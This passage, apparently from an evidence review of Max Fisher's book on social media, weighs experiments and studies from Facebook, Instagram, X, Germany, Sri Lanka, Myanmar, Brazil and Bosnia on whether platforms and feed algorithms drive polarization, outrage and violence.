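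Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.062), and the estimate for Instagram was almost identical. The Facebook result would be statistically significant on its own, but not after the correction Allcott and colleagues had planned for testing many outcomes. If real, the reduction equals about a year and a half of the long-term growth in affective polarization. They found no significant effect on issue polarization and could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD, so the 0.10 SD fall of 2018 did not recur.

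Gentzkow suggested to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that Facebook makes little difference during a presidential election because people already know enough about politics. The choice of issues in the survey may also affect the result. Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out in an average. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and may have reduced it among strong Republicans, which would happen if both groups had moved slightly to the left.

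People who left Facebook still reported getting political information about 25 times a week, compared with an average of 26 in the control group. They posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. They knew less about the news but were somewhat better at recognizing false stories, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The overall improvement was not significant after correction, however. Their confidence in the election's legitimacy did not change, but Facebook restored their accounts just after election day, so the experiment missed most of the "Stop the Steal" campaign that followed.

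The sample was also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. Weighting can correct for differences in party or education, but not for differences in willingness to give up Facebook for $150, and the people most absorbed in it may have refused.

A later experiment from the project removed only political advertisements, for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and reports no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout. This result matters less for Fisher's argument, which is about the posts that platforms promote for free, but it weakens the alternative explanation that Facebook might polarize its users through political advertising.

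### Could the experiments have missed the effect?

In September 2024, Science published a letter in which Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues criticized the chronological feed experiment. After the 2020 election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to slow false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the experiment had therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic one that showed the control group less misinformation than usual. An editorial in the journal agreed that readers needed this context. Guess and colleagues replied that they had already said in their paper that a different algorithm might have produced different results.

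The criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from untrustworthy news. It weakens the findings on polarization less, because participants had spent almost six weeks on their assigned feeds before the election, and the deactivation experiment ended before most of the emergency period began. Still, nobody has run the same test on the Facebook of 2016 or 2018, the version Fisher mostly describes.

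The length of the experiments is a bigger problem. The academics acknowledged when the first papers came out, as Fortune reported, that the work covered only a few months. Suppose that Facebook were responsible for all the current growth in affective polarization, that its effect built up steadily, and that a better feed merely stopped the growth. In three months, the treatment and control groups would then drift apart by about 0.005 SD. To detect a difference that small, an experiment would need roughly 300,000 people in each group. So a null result after three months is compatible with a large effect over decades. (Facebook can't have caused the whole rise since 1978, of course, because it opened in 2004.)

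This defence creates a problem for Fisher, because he cites a four-week experiment as evidence of dramatic effects. If a month away from Facebook really undid a decade of polarization, then five weeks away in 2020 should have done something similar, and Allcott and colleagues would easily have seen it. The 2020 results count heavily against the claim that the effects are fast and large, though Fisher can still argue that they are slow and hard to detect.

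Even a very long experiment of this kind would miss some effects, because it changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. Participants' friends still shared posts from algorithmic feeds, newspapers still wrote headlines that would do well on Facebook, and politicians still learned which attacks spread. If all this makes the whole country angrier, the treatment and control groups both get angrier. For example, if Facebook raised everyone's polarization by 0.3 SD, entirely through its influence on television news and party leaders, the experiment would measure no effect, because people who left Facebook would still watch the news and hear the leaders.

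Allcott and colleagues list this among the limits of their own study. It is the best reason not to treat the Meta experiments as settling whether Fisher is right, since his thesis is about how social media has changed society. But it only explains how an effect could exist without appearing in these data. To show that the effect exists, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities or compare places that social media reached at different times.

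Participants had also used Facebook for years before researchers changed their feeds. If it had already shaped their opinions, friendships and habits, three months of a different feed might not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects differed between newer and longer-term users. This is weak evidence against the idea, since even the newer users were not new to social media. Showing people fewer like-minded posts did not reduce polarization, but this does not prove that showing them more would be harmless. The researchers avoided that test for ethical reasons. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the concern is realistic. In this experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions, and switching it off did not change them back.

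## What do studies of Twitter (X) and of countries outside the United States show?

In the summer of 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), Gauthier and colleagues paid active American users to stay for about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers didn't need the company's cooperation because users could already choose between the two feeds. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

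About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram measured only the effect of switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations (SD). For opinions, positive numbers mean a move to the right.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
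|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the platform | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Party identity and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect on every outcome in the table except the last, while switching it off had no significant effects. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Most of this change seems to have come from Republicans and independents. If so, the algorithm slightly widened the gap between the parties on these issues,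 but the sample is too small to be sure.

The part of the experiment that switched the algorithm off had three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching it off had no effect. The P value for all opinions combined implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes a move to the left as large as the 0.12 SD move to the right.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to how people responded to the algorithm's suggestions. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. It also favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. Some users then followed the conservative activists they had seen, and would keep seeing their posts after switching the algorithm off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm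 contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

This can't be the whole explanation, because by the end only 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not. For most people, something else would have to sustain the new opinions. Nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again during the experiment, so the two columns of the table describe different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they can't rule out that differences in personality explain it.

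Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that Facebook and Instagram had already influenced their long-time users before researchers switched the algorithm off and got a null result. That weakens the case against Fisher's claims about harm, but it also casts doubt on his remedy, because turning off the algorithm may come too late for existing users.

The X experiment does not support Fisher's claim that social media makes people more hostile to the other party. Switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions on current issues but did not detectably change how they felt about the parties, as measured by a combination of party identity and affective polarization. The P value implies that any average effect on this measure was probably smaller than 0.04 SD in either direction.

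### Do platforms teach people to be outraged?

Fisher's mechanism also requires that users who get likes for outrage produce more of it. According to SuperSummary's outline of the book, he concludes from the MAD model that users rewarded for outrage "internalize the compulsion". The main evidence comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), in which Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted.

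Fisher is right about the direction of the effect, but it is small. Someone who posts one outraged tweet a day would post about one extra every 40 days. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects can add up over time and across a network. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. We therefore can't assume that the 2 or 3 percent increase compounds daily.

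The tweets can't show that likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter. Participants repeatedly chose which of two tweets to post, and they gradually chose more outraged ones when those got more likes. This establishes cause, but the researchers had told participants to earn as many likes as possible, and someone can learn that outrage earns likes without becoming an angrier person. Brady and colleagues say they measured the expression of outrage and not the emotion, so the word "internalize" goes beyond their evidence.

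Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers thought people who posted were more outraged than those people said they were. The error was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media, and it led people to overestimate how hostile and extreme whole groups were. This supports Fisher's point, in his 200-post example, that other people can come to look angrier than they are.

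### What Twitter's ranking promotes

Posts that attack the other side get more engagement, but that doesn't by itself show that algorithms promote them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a 2021 paper on Facebook and Twitter, acknowledges that the algorithms' contribution was unclear. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the contribution of Twitter's algorithm directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which feed each came from.

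The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other side (by 0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD). This is good evidence for Fisher's claim that ranking promotes outrage and division, because the comparison accounts for whom people chose to follow. But readers gave these ratings immediately after each tweet, so the 0.17 SD doesn't measure a lasting change in attitude.

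Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why an algorithm that learns from behaviour might choose posts that users like less. In a sample of 715 American users, the accounts people followed generally reflected their values, while the posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but replied to things that fitted less well. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm counts an angry reply as a sign of interest, it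 will show the user more posts that provoke anger. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally.

Platforms could instead rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed, it was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. This kind of ranking might therefore make feeds more pleasant without making them fairer to the other party.

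### Moving hostile posts up or down

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds within seconds. It used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X with the extension for ten days. After three days with no changes, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds, added more of them to others, and left the rest unchanged.

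People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of growth in affective polarization in the United States. The version published in Science, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable difference in the effects between the parties.

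This is the best experimental evidence that the content of a feed can make people more hostile to their opponents. It may have succeeded where the Facebook experiments failed because it removed far more hostility. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile, and the extension cut people's exposure by 91 percent. On Facebook, halving uncivil content removed about four posts a day. (The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough.)

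The size of the effect is uncertain, because both intervals nearly reach zero. Oddly, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as removing almost all of them, although the intervals are wide enough for this to be chance. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether the change lasted. The reduction in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

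The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm makes people more polarized than a chronological feed would, because no participant used one. But it suggests that ranking hostile posts lower is a better remedy than Fisher's. This left the algorithm, likes and counters in place, and it did not detectably reduce how much people used X.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Fisher's best quantitative evidence for the violence claim comes from Germany, where about a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. Daring Fireball's *Research Suggests Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany* (2018) quotes the New York Times article in which he and Amanda Taub reported on work by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz. Fisher and Taub wrote that attacks on refugees were about 50 percent more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. The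 economists then lowered the figure to 35 percent, according to The Verge Today's *Facebook germany refugee violence study criticism*, and Fisher later used the lower figure.

The data contain 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks, so the average municipality had one incident every 149 weeks. A 35 percent higher rate would be one every 110 weeks. Two-thirds of the incidents were property damage, which could include graffiti, and about 750 were arson or assault.

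The comparison also can't establish cause, because towns with more Facebook users may differ in other ways. Later versions of the paper, including the one published in 2021, report a different main result. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) counted the weekly posts mentioning refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). When there were more such posts, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users than in otherwise similar towns with few.

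They then looked at what happened when people lost access. Facebook had major outages in Germany in nine of the 111 weeks, and hundreds of local internet failures cut off individual towns. If Facebook was spreading the hatred that led to attacks, the extra attacks in high-usage towns should have disappeared during outages, and they did. The economists also found that other popular topics on the AfD page, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks.

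This is a clever design, and much better evidence than a simple comparison of towns. But the test that uses local internet failures depends on very few incidents. The summary statistics imply only about 300 cases in which a town lost access in a given week, and about two incidents would be expected across them at the average rate. The nationwide Facebook outages are more informative, since about 270 incidents would normally occur in nine weeks, but nine weeks is still a small sample. Müller and Schwarz wrote in their 2019 abstract that outages "fully undo" the correlation, but dropped the phrase from the 2020 abstract.

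Critics also questioned how the study measured Facebook use. Müller and Schwarz couldn't see how many people in each town used the site, so they counted users of the AfD page or, for a less political measure, the Nutella page. The average municipality had about eight AfD users and five Nutella users in the data. The Verge Today's writer was most concerned about the weekly timing. Weekly totals can't show whether posts came before attacks, and an attack could prompt people to post about refugees.

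Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spreads hatred that has other sources, and they are careful not to say that it creates such violence from nothing. Even if they are right, an outage removes all of Facebook, so it can't show whether the algorithm was responsible. People who followed the AfD page would have seen many of its posts even in a chronological feed.

Later work gives the argument some support. In 2017, Germany passed a law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for not deleting illegal content. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. That supports removing hateful posts, which is different from turning off the algorithm. *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) found that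 social networks spread violence from places with far-right protests to places without any, but that newspaper coverage did too. Known extremists acting alone committed most of these crimes.

### Sri Lanka, Myanmar and Brazil

The evidence from Sri Lanka is much weaker. Fisher treats the end of the anti-Muslim riots in March 2018 as a kind of experiment, in which the government blocked social media and the mobs went home. But the government declared a state of emergency on 6 March, the day before the block. It also sent troops to the district of Kandy, where the violence was worst, and imposed curfews there. Any of these measures could have ended the riots, and many Sri Lankans used virtual private networks to get around the block. In May 2019, the government blocked Facebook and WhatsApp during another wave of anti-Muslim riots, and mobs killed a man later the same day. The rumours that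 spread on Facebook before the 2018 riots may well have contributed to them, but the timing of the block doesn't show that they did.

The evidence from Myanmar is mostly posts, testimony and investigations. The chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said in 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Journalists found that the army had secretly run Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya, and Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough to prevent incitement. This is strong evidence that the perpetrators used Facebook and that the company failed to stop them, but it doesn't show how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. An army's propaganda campaign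 is also closer to the misuse by outsiders that Fisher first suspected than to an algorithm that stirs up outrage by itself.

Hachette's description of *The Chaos Machine* (2023) also attributes the election of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's far-right president from 2019 to 2022, to a breakdown driven by apps and algorithms. Fisher and Taub's reporting from Brazil relied on interviews with people who said YouTube had changed their politics, and on a map of recommendations between channels. Interviews can show that YouTube changed some people's politics, but not how many votes it changed. The election also followed a deep recession and a huge corruption scandal. The map, like other channel maps, doesn't show what people watched.

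### Polarization in other countries

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021) found that people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who left Facebook for a week ended up with more negative views of other ethnic groups than people who stayed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Facebook makes ethnic hatred worse. Nejla Asimovic and three colleagues ran the study in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when posts about the war are especially common.

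The effect in the Bosnian experiment was mainly among people whose offline surroundings were ethnically uniform. A plausible explanation is that Facebook was one of the few places where they met members of other groups, so leaving it exposed them more to the views of their own. A later experiment in Cyprus did not reproduce the overall effect, so the evidence doesn't show that Facebook generally reduces ethnic hostility. But the Bosnian result contradicts the idea that leaving social media reliably makes people more tolerant, and it comes from the kind of divided society that Fisher worries about most.

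Comparisons of countries over decades cover longer periods than experiments do, but they make causes harder to identify. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared surveys from 12 wealthy democracies over about 40 years. Affective polarization rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries, and fell in six, including Britain, Sweden and Germany. The internet and social media spread in all 12 countries, so they can't be sufficient to make a country more polarized.

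Social media platforms could still worsen polarization in combination with particularly American conditions, such as the two-party system or partisan cable news. Fisher made a similar point to Hickey about causes that multiply one another. Polarization in Britain or Sweden might also have fallen further without social media. But the comparison between countries makes it hard to attribute most of the American rise to platforms.

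The best evidence linking Facebook to violence comes from Germany, where average polarization fell. These findings are compatible because the attacks on refugees required at most a few thousand perpetrators in a country of more than 80 million. As Müller and Schwarz point out, social media could contribute to violent crime even if it had no effect on overall polarization.
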